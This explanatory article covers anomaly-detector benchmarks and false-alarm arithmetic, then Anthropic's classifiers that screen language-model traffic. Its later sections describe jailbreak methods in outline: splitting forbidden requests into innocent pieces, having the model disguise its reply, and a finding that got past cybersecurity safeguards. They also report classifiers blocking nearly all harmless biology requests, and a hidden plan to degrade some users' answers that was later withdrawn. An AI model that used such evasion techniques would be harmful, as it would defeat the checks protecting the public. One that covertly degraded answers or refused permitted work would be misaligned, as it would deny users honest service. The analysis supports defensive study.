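*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) set up a common benchmark for such detectors. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, the anomalies come from six datasets. Two of them, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, are "near" anomalies because they also show objects, though of other kinds. The "far" anomalies are handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenes. The table gives each classifier's AUROC, in percent, averaged over all the anomaly sets, as listed in *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026).

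| Score | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet, 200 classes | ImageNet, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 89.83 | 78.60 | 87.41 | 81.55 |
| Energy | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 | 84.03 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87.88 | 65.82 | 69.60 | 66.72 |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 92.19 | 81.66 | 88.52 | 82.55 |

The softmax baseline from 2016 is within about three points of the best of the four on every dataset. Both it and the energy score add almost no computation. Nearest-neighbour distance has to search stored features from 50,000 training images for CIFAR-10 and 1.2 million for ImageNet. When Park and colleagues timed several detectors on ImageNet, this method took substantially longer than a simple score, both to set up and to run.

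Park and colleagues' own detector, FOLD, takes about as long as an ordinary pass through the network. It measures how sharply the energy score curves as the features change, because unfamiliar inputs tend to produce more curvature. Its average AUROC over the four datasets was 87.20%, compared with 86.23% for nearest-neighbour distance. FOLD has one setting, and its best value varies between datasets. When they chose that value automatically from normal images alone, the average fell to 86.24%. An operator with no example anomalies might therefore gain speed from FOLD but little accuracy.

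### Training with example outliers

A developer who can retrain the classifier has another option. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, added a large collection of unrelated inputs to the training data and taught the network to be uncertain about them. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, write the objective in this form:

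min_θ E_normal[ J(θ, x, y) ] + α · E_outlier[ J(θ, x′, u) ]

The first term is the ordinary training loss. In the second, x′ is an outlier and u is a target that gives every class the same share, or 10% each when there are ten classes. The weight α sets how much the outliers count in the total loss. The developer hopes the network will also spread its softmax shares across the classes for anomalies that weren't in its training data, so that the largest share is low enough to flag.

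The supplement to *RankOOD* (2026) compares outlier exposure with the softmax baseline on the OpenOOD tests. The figures are AUROC in percent.

| Classifier and anomalies | Softmax baseline | Outlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, near | 88.03 | 94.82 |
| CIFAR-10, far | 90.73 | 96.00 |
| CIFAR-100, near | 80.27 | 88.30 |
| CIFAR-100, far | 77.76 | 81.41 |
| ImageNet with 200 classes, near | 83.34 | 84.84 |
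| ImageNet with 200 classes, far | 90.13 | 89.02 |

The improvement is large for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet classifier improves only slightly on near anomalies and gets worse on far ones. Part of the CIFAR result may reflect the choice of training outliers. For both CIFAR classifiers, OpenOOD takes these from 597 categories of the larger ImageNet collection. Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near test sets, contains similar pictures from other categories of the same collection. *RankOOD* warns that outlier exposure favours anomalies like those used in training. In Li and colleagues' experiment with a CIFAR-10 classifier, outlier exposure improved detection on most of the anomaly sets but not on handwritten digits, which look least like the training outliers.

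Unlike the four scores above, outlier exposure changes the classifier's parameters, so it can also lower accuracy. Li and colleagues trained the same small network on CIFAR-10 with and without outliers from OpenOOD's collection. They report that outlier exposure significantly reduced clean accuracy, and that accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered images of the same ten classes, such as ones with added noise.

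The second loss is probably more serious in practice. Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain about many kinds of unfamiliar images, and a blurred picture of a dog may look more like those images than like a sharp picture of a dog. A hospital that buys a new scanner would want its classifier to cope with slightly different images, and this training could make it worse at this. As with adversarial training, the operator can't recover the lost accuracy by turning the detector off.

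### Two meanings of FPR95

Since AUROC doesn't describe any single threshold, researchers also report FPR95, the false positive rate at a true positive rate of 95%. Its meaning depends on which inputs they call positive:

- If normal inputs are positive, the threshold accepts 95% of normal inputs, and FPR95 is the share of anomalies that it also accepts. This is a miss rate, measured at a false alarm rate of 5%.
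- If anomalies are positive, the threshold catches 95% of anomalies, and FPR95 is the share of normal inputs that it flags. This is a false alarm rate, measured at a miss rate of 5%.

Li and colleagues use the first meaning, and Zhang, Yang and colleagues use the second. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) also give the first meaning in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, but they calculated their results with OpenOOD's software.

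Judging by their figures, Stoica and colleagues seem to have described FPR95 incorrectly. For a CIFAR-100 classifier shown house numbers, they report 58.43% for the softmax baseline and 53.19% for the energy score. *RankOOD*, which takes its baseline results from OpenOOD, lists 59.07% and 53.62%. The two papers' results for textures and scenes are even closer. Both papers are almost certainly reporting the same quantity, and OpenOOD's developers are more likely to have defined it correctly.

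A detector's miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate can be close to its false-alarm rate at a 95% detection rate, so it is easy to overlook when one is mistaken for the other. Suppose the anomaly scores of normal and anomalous inputs both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and their averages are d apart. The threshold that flags 5% of normal inputs is 1.645 above the normal average, so it misses a share Φ(1.645 − d) of the anomalies, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. The threshold that catches 95% of anomalies is 1.645 below the anomalous average, and it flags the same share, Φ(1.645 − d), of the normal inputs.

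Real scores may not follow this pattern, so the two figures can differ. Even when the figures match, the two thresholds produce very different numbers of alarms.

### Alarms in a million inputs

OpenMax, an older detector for fixed classifiers, has an average FPR95 of 34.33% over the six CIFAR-10 anomaly sets. Outlier exposure averages 15.4% over the same sets. Its FPR95 of 19.84% on near anomalies and 13.13% on far ones are the lowest CIFAR-10 figures in *RankOOD*'s comparison of more than 30 methods.

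If the operator sets the detector to accept 95% of normal inputs, it flags the other 5% of the 999,000 normal inputs, producing 49,950 false alarms. OpenMax, with a miss rate of 34.33%, catches 657 of the 1,000 anomalies, so about 1.3% of its alarms are real. Outlier exposure, with a miss rate of 15.4%, catches 846, so about 1.7% of its alarms are real. Outlier exposure misses fewer than half as many anomalies as OpenMax, but the operator would hardly notice the difference in the share of alarms that are real.

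If the published figures are false alarm rates, as OpenOOD's definition implies, they apply to a different threshold. At that threshold, both detectors catch 950 anomalies, but OpenMax produces about 343,000 false alarms and outlier exposure about 153,500. Fewer than 1% of the alarms from either detector are real.

An operator could instead set the false alarm rate at 0.05%, for about 500 false alarms, but the detector would miss more anomalies. FPR95 doesn't show how many, though the normal distributions above give a rough estimate. OpenMax's FPR95 of 34.33% corresponds to averages 2.05 standard deviations apart, and outlier exposure's 15.4% to averages 2.67 apart. The new threshold is 3.29 standard deviations above the average for normal inputs, so OpenMax would catch about 11% of anomalies and outlier exposure about 27%.

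| Threshold | Detector | False alarms | Anomalies caught | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 5% of normal inputs | OpenMax | 49,950 | 657 | 1.3% |
| Flags 5% of normal inputs | Outlier exposure | 49,950 | 846 | 1.7% |
| Catches 95% of anomalies | OpenMax | 343,000 | 950 | 0.3% |
| Catches 95% of anomalies | Outlier exposure | 153,500 | 950 | 0.6% |
| Flags 0.05% of normal inputs | OpenMax | 500 | 107 (estimate) | 18% |
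| Flags 0.05% of normal inputs | Outlier exposure | 500 | 266 (estimate) | 35% |

In general, if a share π of inputs is anomalous, the false alarm rate is a and the miss rate is m, the share of alarms that are real is

π(1 − m) / [ π(1 − m) + (1 − π)a ]

When anomalies are rare, half the alarms are real only if the false alarm rate, a, is close to π(1 − m), the fraction of all inputs that are anomalies the detector catches. In this example, a detector that catches 657 anomalies would need a false alarm rate of about 0.07%, and a rate of 5% is more than 70 times that.

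If a reviewer needs one minute per alarm, the 5% threshold with OpenMax creates 843 hours of work, or about 105 eight-hour shifts. Only one in 77 of those alarms would be a real anomaly, so alarm fatigue is likely. The 0.05% threshold creates about ten hours of work, which one or two people could do, but the system then misses nearly nine anomalies in ten.

These figures depend heavily on how common anomalies are. If 10% of inputs were anomalous, OpenMax at the 5% threshold would produce 45,000 false alarms and catch about 65,700 anomalies, so 59% of its alarms would be real. The same detector could be useful for sorting a mixed archive of photographs but nearly useless for monitoring a system that rarely receives an anomaly.

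An operator can choose the threshold from normal inputs alone, but the false alarm rate will stay the same only if later inputs resemble them. Zhang, Yang and colleagues therefore added a test in which altered pictures of the known classes, such as a blurred dog, also count as normal. They found that this test was significantly challenging for all current detectors. In use, a dirty lens or a change of supplier could cause a surge of false alarms even if the classifier still gave the right answers.

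### What a classifier doesn't learn about other classes

Li and colleagues argue that better scores cannot fully solve this problem, because a classifier learns only what separates its own classes, and that may not separate them from anything else. They trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats', since the network had not been trained to tell the two apart. Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

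To find out how much information the features contain, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both normal images and the anomalies. An operator could do this only by knowing the anomalies in advance. Even with this advantage, the classifier couldn't fully separate the two groups on the harder datasets. With features from DINOv2, a very large network trained on images from the internet, its AUROC was still more than 5% below the maximum. Li and colleagues call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because a more complex classifier might separate the groups better.

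Much of the remaining error came from features unrelated to the difference between normal images and anomalies. When Li and colleagues used their knowledge of the anomalies to keep only the most useful combinations of features, detection with Mahalanobis distance improved by more than 10 points of AUROC on average. But the best combinations for one set of anomalies made detection worse on others.

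Scores based on the classifier's confidence fail differently, because classifiers can be unsure about normal images and confident about anomalies. A photograph of a desk and a keyboard is a normal ImageNet picture, but the classifier may be unsure which label to give it. When Li and colleagues kept only normal images with several valid labels, confidence-based scores separated them from anomalies with an AUROC of only about 60%. Striped textures belong to no ImageNet class, yet the classifiers were as confident about them as about normal images. Across 14 ImageNet models, when these scores accepted 95% of normal images, they also accepted more than 60% of anomalies on average.

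Li and colleagues also tested several proposed remedies:

- Combining a feature-based score with a confidence-based one improved results for some models and datasets but not consistently.
- Averaging over many possible versions of a network measures uncertainty about its parameters. That uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, whether or not anomalies are still possible.
- Adding an "anything else" class worked when the examples resembled later anomalies. A network that learned to tell keyboards from porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its other examples, recognised bottles and cans as anomalies but had trouble with hamsters and mice.

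A generative model can be used to flag inputs with a low p(x), their estimated density under the training distribution. But the chance that x is an anomaly depends on the ratio p(x | anomaly) / p(x), and p(x | anomaly) is unknown. Suppose normal inputs are centred on 0 and anomalies on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. An accurate model of the normal inputs gives −2 and 2 the same density, although −2 is far more likely to be normal. A deliberately wrong model centred far below zero would rank the inputs better, because the density it assigns would fall as x increases.

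These results are strong evidence against relying on a detector to catch every unfamiliar input. The scores may still be useful, since an operator may care less about where an input came from than about whether the classifier got it wrong. Flagging a photograph with two valid labels counts as a false alarm in these benchmarks, but the photograph may still deserve a second look. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, found that simple scores based on softmax probabilities were the best at identifying a classifier's mistakes, both for convolutional networks (the older standard design for images) and for vision transformers.

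### Choosing a detector for a new domain

An operator who chooses the detector with the best published results can still end up with a weak one, because rankings change between datasets. ASH removes the smaller features and rescales the rest before computing a score. Among the baselines listed by Park and colleagues, it has the highest AUROC on ImageNet with 1,000 classes, at 88.71%, but the lowest of 13 methods on CIFAR-10, at 77.42%.

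De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026), in *Level, Sharpness, and Corpus*, studied the problem in vision-language models. These models learn to match images with text, so a user can create a classifier by supplying class names. The study compared seven detectors on 17 sets of normal images, including birds, food, satellite photographs and drawings. Every detector had an FPR95 of at least 89% on at least one set. Random guessing would score 95% under either meaning of FPR95, so each detector was at best slightly better than guessing on its worst set.

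De la Jara and colleagues also repeated part of the test with three vision-language models. The best detector changed with the model in 7 of 13 cases, and most of these reversals were too large to be explained by chance.

They trace many of the reversals to the difference between softmax and energy scores. An image's level is how strongly it matches its best class, and its sharpness is how far that match exceeds its average match over all classes. The two earlier images, with scores of 10, 2 and 1 and of 3, −5 and −6, have the same sharpness but different levels. For bird photographs, a score based on level had an FPR95 of 2%, compared with 23% for a softmax score. On ImageNet, sharpness worked better than level.

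Some detectors add a third source of information, a list of other words that the image might match. NegLabel, for example, takes its words from WordNet, a dictionary-like database, and flags an image that matches them too well. Compared with the softmax score, it lowered FPR95 by 13.1 points on ImageNet but raised it by 6.8 points on CIFAR-100 and by 38.4 points on handwritten digits. It used almost the same words each time, and they evidently worked poorly for detecting anomalies among tiny pictures and digits.

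De la Jara and colleagues propose combining the signals cautiously, by converting the level, the sharpness and an existing detector's score into percentiles among normal images and using the lowest of the three. An image at the 90th percentile for the detector, the 70th for level and the 2nd for sharpness scores 2%. The method needs normal images from the new domain but no anomalies. In a balanced average over groups of datasets, it lowered the softmax detector's FPR95 from 42.6% to 30.5%. That is a substantial improvement, but the error rate is still far too high for a system in which anomalies are rare.

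Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors would suit a trained classifier by measuring how tightly its features cluster by class and how closely the class averages line up with the weights of its last layer. They used these measurements from one type of network to predict a shortlist of detectors for another type. The shortlist's extra error over the best detector in hindsight was 55% to 80% lower than that of the strongest single detector used everywhere.

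This comparison makes the shortlist look better than it would be in practice, because it uses the error of the best detector on the list. An operator without example anomalies wouldn't know which detector was best. The method can still narrow the options, but the operator would need realistic anomalies from the new domain to choose among them.

### Alarms in systems that act over time

Image benchmarks treat each input separately. A robot or an industrial controller receives a stream of related readings, and its own actions affect later readings. The operator therefore needs to know how soon an alarm will come after something goes wrong and how often false alarms will occur.

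In *OOD-RL-Bench*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) tested eight detectors on a simulated spacecraft that had learned to land by trial and error (reinforcement learning). They fitted the detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on 20 other flights for each of nine kinds of fault, including noisy sensors, a stuck engine and a gradual change in how the craft moved. Each flight lasted up to 500 steps, and the faults in the test flights began at step 166.

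Two detectors did best overall. The first predicts the next state from the current state and action, then measures the prediction error. The second summarises recent readings with statistics such as their average and trend. Mittag and colleagues define FPR95 as the share of fault-free steps that a detector flags when it catches 95% of faulty ones. FPR95 averaged 37.8% for the prediction-based detector and 38.4% for the statistical one.

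At that rate, either detector would flag about 127 of the 334 steps after step 166 in a fault-free flight. An operator could merge consecutive alarms into one, but a detector that sounds during more than a third of normal operation would still be hard to use. The average also covers large differences between faults. The statistical detector separated noisy sensor readings from normal ones almost perfectly, but when the main engine began to respond differently, no detector had an FPR95 below 76%.

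The prediction-based detector had the highest average AUROC, at 87.4%, but was one of the slowest, taking an average of 272 steps to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score it had given in a set of normal flights, which limits false alarms but makes it slow to react. The statistical detector had an average AUROC of 83.9% and took 49 steps. When the fault changed the scale of the craft's movements, the prediction-based detector had an AUROC of 92.7% and a delay of 297 steps, compared with 89.9% and 27 steps for the statistical detector. An operator who chose by AUROC alone would get most alarms too late to act on them.

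Normal behaviour can also change during a flight. One detector's AUROC of 90.1% was inflated because its scores differed between early and late steps even when nothing was wrong. When Mittag and colleagues compared faulty and normal flights at the same steps, its AUROC fell to 53.9%. With a single fixed threshold, such a detector would raise alarms because of the time elapsed, even without a fault.

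The study covers one simple simulation and one trained controller, and Mittag and colleagues present it as a demonstration of their benchmark. Its error rates won't apply directly to a factory or a vehicle. An operator would have to record normal operation long enough to count the false alarms per shift, then introduce realistic faults and measure how long the detector takes to react at the same threshold.

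## Classifiers that screen language model traffic

An anomaly detector flags unfamiliar inputs. Companies that offer language models to the public need a different kind of filter, because most unfamiliar requests are harmless and some dangerous ones look ordinary. These companies train their models to decline requests for help with, say, chemical weapons, but users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a forbidden answer anyway. As a second check, a safety classifier screens requests and replies for prohibited content and can stop a reply partway through.

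Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, has published figures on how much computation its classifiers use, how often they raise false alarms and how often they miss what they should catch, first in research and then in a commercial product. The company measured nearly all of these figures itself.

### The first Constitutional Classifiers

Constitutional Classifiers are named after a "constitution", a written list of rules about which content a model may produce. The rules in Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) allow recipes for mustard, for example, but forbid recipes for mustard gas. Claude used the rules to generate many samples of allowed and forbidden requests and replies. Anthropic had some samples translated and others rewritten in the style of known jailbreaks, then trained one classifier on requests and another on replies. To cover a new topic, the company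 can rewrite the rules and generate new samples without waiting for examples from real attacks.

Over two months, 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours testing an early prototype for a universal jailbreak, a single technique that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. None of them found one, but the prototype refused too many harmless requests and took too much computation to be practical.

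Anthropic tested a revised version on 10,000 computer-generated jailbreak attempts, which succeeded 86% of the time without the classifiers and 4.4% of the time with them. The classifiers increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7% and raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points. The increase in refusals is very uncertain because it amounts to only 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and it was not statistically significant.

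In February 2025 Anthropic invited the public to attack the system for a week. The classifiers held for five days, then four participants got answers to all eight test questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. The 339 people who passed at least one question spent about 3,700 hours on the challenge. An automatic grader showed them whether an answer was detailed enough to be harmful, which gave them an advantage over someone trying to make a weapon, who would have to follow the instructions to find out.

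### Checking the reply against the request

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports two general ways around this design. An attacker could split a forbidden request into harmless-looking pieces, which the input classifier missed, or get the model to disguise its reply, which the output classifier missed. Both attacks worked because each classifier received only one side of the conversation.

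These tricks also make the model less competent, so attackers get worse answers than ordinary users do. In a test on graduate-level science questions, one trick lowered the accuracy of Claude Opus 4 from 74.2% to 49%, and another lowered it to 32.3%. But the loss varies so much between tricks that attackers can probably find others that lower accuracy less.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the two classifiers with a single "exchange classifier", which evaluates the request and then re-evaluates the whole conversation every few words as the model writes its reply. A disguised reply is easier to recognise alongside the request that set up the disguise. The change increased the classifiers' computation by 50%, because the old system had used a smaller model to screen replies.

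To compare the two systems, Cunningham and colleagues had people try to make them answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They counted an attack as a high-risk vulnerability if it drew answers to more than five of the questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. Attackers found 13 such vulnerabilities in the old system over 695,000 queries, or 0.01871 per thousand. They found two in the exchange classifier over 226,000 queries, or 0.00885 per thousand.

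### A cheap first stage

Most traffic is plainly harmless, so running a large classifier on all of it wastes computation. A classifier cascade runs a small classifier on everything and passes only suspicious exchanges to a larger one. The small classifier can raise many false alarms without troubling users, because each alarm triggers a second check instead of a refusal.

The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' cascade flagged about 10% of traffic, or 100,000 queries per million. After the second stage, the system refused only about 360 per million.

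The first classifier takes about a third as much computation as the second, so suppose they take one and three units per exchange. Screening 100 exchanges with the first takes 100 units, and rechecking ten of them with the second takes another 30, for a total of 130. Using the second classifier on all 100 would take 300. The first classifier accounts for 100 of the 130 units, or 77%, the share that Cunningham and colleagues report.

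The new system needed 5.4 times less computation than the exchange classifier, but only part of the saving came from the cascade. The updated second-stage classifier alone would have cut the computation to a third. Attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost the same rate as for the exchange classifier. None of these attacks worked on all eight questions, but experts outside the paid testing programme found universal jailbreaks for the new system, with considerable effort and automated tools.

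### Probes on the model's own activations

Because the first stage took 77% of the cascade's computation, Cunningham and colleagues looked for a way to screen all traffic without running a second model. As a language model processes each token (a word or part of a word), every layer produces a list of numbers called activations. The model needs these to write its reply, so they are available at no extra cost. A linear activation probe multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results:

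z = w · a + b

Here a is the list of activations from all the layers, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. The probability that the exchange is harmful is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), so a z of 0 means 50% and a z of 3 means 95%. For one publicly available model with 27 billion parameters, the probe would take about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A small separate classifier with four billion parameters would take about eight billion operations per token, or 21,000 times as many.

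A probe that classifies every token separately would raise a false alarm whenever one token scored highly. The training procedure therefore averages the score z over 16 consecutive tokens. If one token scores 8 and the other 15 score −4, the average is −3.25, which corresponds to a 4% chance of harm, compared with 99.97% for the high-scoring token alone. In use, the system keeps a running average, which requires storing only one number.

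The training labels cause another difficulty because they apply to whole exchanges. Two conversations may open in the same harmless way before one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe towards 50% on the shared opening, since half of its examples are labelled "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weighted the error at each position by e raised to the power of the averaged score. A position that scores 2 counts about 400 times as much as one that scores −4, so a harmless opening has almost no effect on training, but a confident false alarm gets a large penalty.

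The probe missed about 1.4% of the harmful exchanges in a test set of about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks. That was slightly more than a separate classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Claude model, missed. The two made different mistakes, and averaging their scores worked better than using either one. The probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, so it is less suitable for making the final decision alone.

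The final system uses the probe as its first stage. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the exchange goes to the separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores:

z_final = 0.55 · z_probe + 0.45 · z_classifier

The probe escalated about 5.5% of exchanges over a month of real traffic. The table compares the four systems, with the old system's computation set at 100.

| System | Relative compute | Traffic escalated | Traffic refused | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries |
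|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | n/a | 0.073% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.01871 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | n/a | 0.038% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.00885 |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | About 10% | 0.036% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.00878 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | About 5.5% | 0.050% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.00505 |

The compute figures are plausible because they follow from the design. On this scale, running the updated second-stage classifier on all traffic would take about 50 units. Running it on 5.5% of traffic would take 2.75, which is consistent with the reported total of 3.5.

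The vulnerability rates are less certain because they depend on so few successes. If the final system were no better than the first, we would expect 3.7 vulnerabilities in 198,000 queries, and attackers would find one or none about 12% of the time. The three newer systems together had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and we would expect about 19 at the first system's rate, so some improvement is likely. But the systems protected different Claude models, and the questions and rewards changed during the research.

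Earlier attack detectors that relied on a network's internal signals mostly failed against attackers who knew about them. Anthropic's users are in a weaker position than those attackers because they can send text but can't access the model's parameters or activations. The probe's good results apply to this threat model and might not hold for a model whose parameters anyone can download. In that case, an attacker could also remove the classifier.

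### Which refusal rates are comparable

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports an 87% drop in the refusal rate from the original system, but it compares two different measures. The original figure from 2025, 0.38 percentage points, is how much more often a guarded model refused than an unguarded one, estimated from 5,000 conversations. The new figure, 0.05%, is the share of a month's traffic that the classifiers flagged in "shadow" mode, in which they score real requests without blocking any.

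The refusal rates that Cunningham and colleagues report are more comparable. They fell by about a third, from 0.073% to 0.050%. The final system refuses more queries than the two-stage cascade did, 0.050% instead of 0.036%, but uses an eighth of the computation. Traffic varies between months and models, so small differences between these rates may not mean much.

Cunningham and colleagues define the 0.05% as the share of all production queries flagged, though Anthropic also describes it as refusals of harmless queries. Some of the flagged queries may have been harmful, so the false alarm rate could be slightly lower. In the earlier base-rate example, an anomaly detector with a false alarm rate at this level missed most anomalies. Safety classifiers can do better because their developers know what content to look for and can train on examples of it.

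Anthropic says the new system adds roughly 1% to total computation, down from 23.7%, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. The 1% applies to Claude Opus 4 and the 23.7% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the same classifier adds a smaller percentage to a model that takes more computation to run. The claim is still plausible, because a reduction from 100 to 3.5 on the relative scale would turn 23.7% into about 0.8%. At that level, computation is no longer a serious reason to leave the classifiers out.

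### Claude Fable 5 and the safety margin

These low refusal rates applied to a narrow set of weapons topics. In June 2026 Anthropic used classifiers on much broader subjects, and they affected a far larger number of harmless requests.

On June 9, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Anthropic considered the model capable enough at hacking and biology to help someone cause serious harm, so it gave Fable 5 classifiers for cybersecurity, biology and chemistry. Another classifier screens for distillation, which means training a competing model on Claude's answers.

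When a classifier flagged a request to Fable 5, Claude Opus 4.8 answered it instead and the user received a notice. Because flagged requests still got an answer from a capable model, Anthropic could accept more false alarms than if it had refused them.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains how the company set the thresholds. Requests range from clearly harmless through ambiguous to clearly dangerous. A request to find flaws in a program is ambiguous, for example, because both defenders and attackers look for them. Anthropic wanted to block ambiguous and dangerous requests, but a classifier with its threshold exactly at the edge of the ambiguous group would let some of them through by mistake. Anthropic therefore knowingly blocked a band of probably harmless requests as well, which it called a safety margin. The margin for Fable 5 was much larger than for any earlier model.

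The margin also partly protects against jailbreaks, many of which only make a request look slightly safer than it is. If the margin is wide, an attacker who slips a little past the classifier may get only harmless answers.

The margin was widest in biology. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Legitimate and dangerous biology can look very similar. Making a live vaccine requires growing the pathogen it protects against, and scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril from toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic wrote that building a more precise classifier first would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

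If the alternative was no release, the false alarms should be weighed against nobody having Fable 5 at all. A biologist lost access to the model's best answers but would not have had them without a release, and programmers and analysts would not have had the model either. The argument depends on Anthropic's judgement that releasing the model without such safeguards was unacceptable.

Users noticed the margin immediately. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* describes asking Fable 5 "What is protein?" the day after the launch, which triggered the fallback. The same question got a normal answer later that week. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* called the cybersecurity and biology filters quite sensitive and potentially frustrating, but accepted that Anthropic was entitled to use them and was being consistent.

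A hidden safeguard caused much more anger. Anthropic had planned to secretly lower the quality of Fable 5's answers to people who seemed to be developing advanced language models. Researchers objected that they could no longer trust the model's answers or measure its abilities. Within two days of the launch, the company apologised and made these interventions visible (Fortune, 2026). It also warned that users might get more false alarms while it refined the classifiers. Users who can see a fallback can discount the answer or take the question elsewhere, but hidden interference gives them reason to doubt even unaltered answers.

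Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic suspended access to both for everyone. It restored Mythos 5 to some US organisations after the government approved this on June 26, and restored Fable 5 to the public on July 1. The company argued that the technique only reached into the safety margin, since several weaker models could find the same software flaws. It still trained a new classifier that blocked the technique more than 99% of the time, which it acknowledged would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging.

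### How many requests fell back

Published fallback rates for Fable 5 range from under 5% to nearly 100% because they describe different kinds of use. For ordinary use, Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average and that more than 95% of sessions had no fallback. Both figures are percentages of sessions, and a session can contain many requests.

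The share of individual requests flagged was probably much lower. If every session had 20 requests, each with the same independent chance of being flagged, a 5% session rate would correspond to about 0.26% of requests. At the earlier system's rate of 0.05% of requests, about 1% of such sessions would have included a block. These are only rough estimates, because real requests in a session aren't independent and a biologist's may all be about biology.

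The number of blocks also understates how many answers came from the weaker model. *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that after a fallback, the conversation stays with the Opus model until the user switches back. The original request remains in the conversation, so it may trigger the classifier again. The classifiers also screen files, search results and other material that the model reads, so text that someone else wrote can cause a switch.

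Some false alarms also cost users money. Anthropic doesn't charge for a cybersecurity request blocked before the model starts to reply, but it does charge for one blocked by the biology classifier. Anthropic says the charge discourages coordinated attacks, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false alarm rates. A legitimate researcher pays for the blocked request and then for the Opus answer, although Anthropic gives a partial credit.

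Benchmarks had higher fallback rates than ordinary sessions because they contain many difficult science and security questions. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* (2026), an article in the newsletter The Batch, collected results from several evaluators:

- Artificial Analysis recorded fallbacks on about 8% of the tasks in its general index, most of them science questions.
- The evaluators behind Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks, reported refusals on about 35% of tasks.
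- Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

The session figure is more relevant for a company that does mostly paperwork. A virology laboratory would have seen a result closer to the last one.

The evaluators had to decide whether to count an Opus answer as Fable 5's own. On a set of graduate-level science questions, Vals AI gave Fable 5 a score of 93.18% when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions and 55.56% when every block counted as a failure, so fallback recovered almost 38 points. But customers who use Anthropic's API, as most evaluators did, get a refusal unless they have set up the fallback themselves.

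Falling back to another model recovers less performance on harder tasks. On Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it completed without interference. The pass rate was 17.6% for tasks that the safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two groups contained different tasks, so the fallback may not explain the whole difference.

Anthropic required all requests and replies to be stored for 30 days so that it could investigate misuse, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which keeps its test questions secret, declined to run its verified tests under that condition. Safeguards can also make progress in AI harder to follow. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* notes that some newer models score below older ones from the same family on tests of biological capability because their safeguards refuse risky tasks. Someone looking only at the scores might conclude that the underlying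 models had become less capable.

### The revisions from August to November

On August 7, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier for Fable 5. Staff had rewritten the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. Biology fallbacks fell by about 85% in Anthropic's testing. Users could ask about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology with far fewer interruptions. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back, now to the newer Claude Opus 5, so the company did not recommend Fable 5 for professional biology research.

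Two later versions of the model reduced the interruptions again:

| Date in 2026 | Version | Reported reduction | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Fable 5, new biology classifier | About 85% fewer biology fallbacks | Fable 5 at launch |
| September | Fable 5.1 | About 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions per coding session | Previous safeguards on Fable 5 |
| November | Fable 5.2 | About 55% fewer blocks overall (60% in cybersecurity, 40% in biology) | Fable 5.1 |

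Better classifiers account for only part of these reductions. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* explains that the company also began to allow searches for software flaws, though not the development of code to exploit them. Allowing requests it had previously chosen to block lowers the number of blocks without making the classifier more accurate. According to the same announcement, the 85% reduction applies to harmless questions about elementary biology and medicine, a narrower claim than Anthropic made in August.

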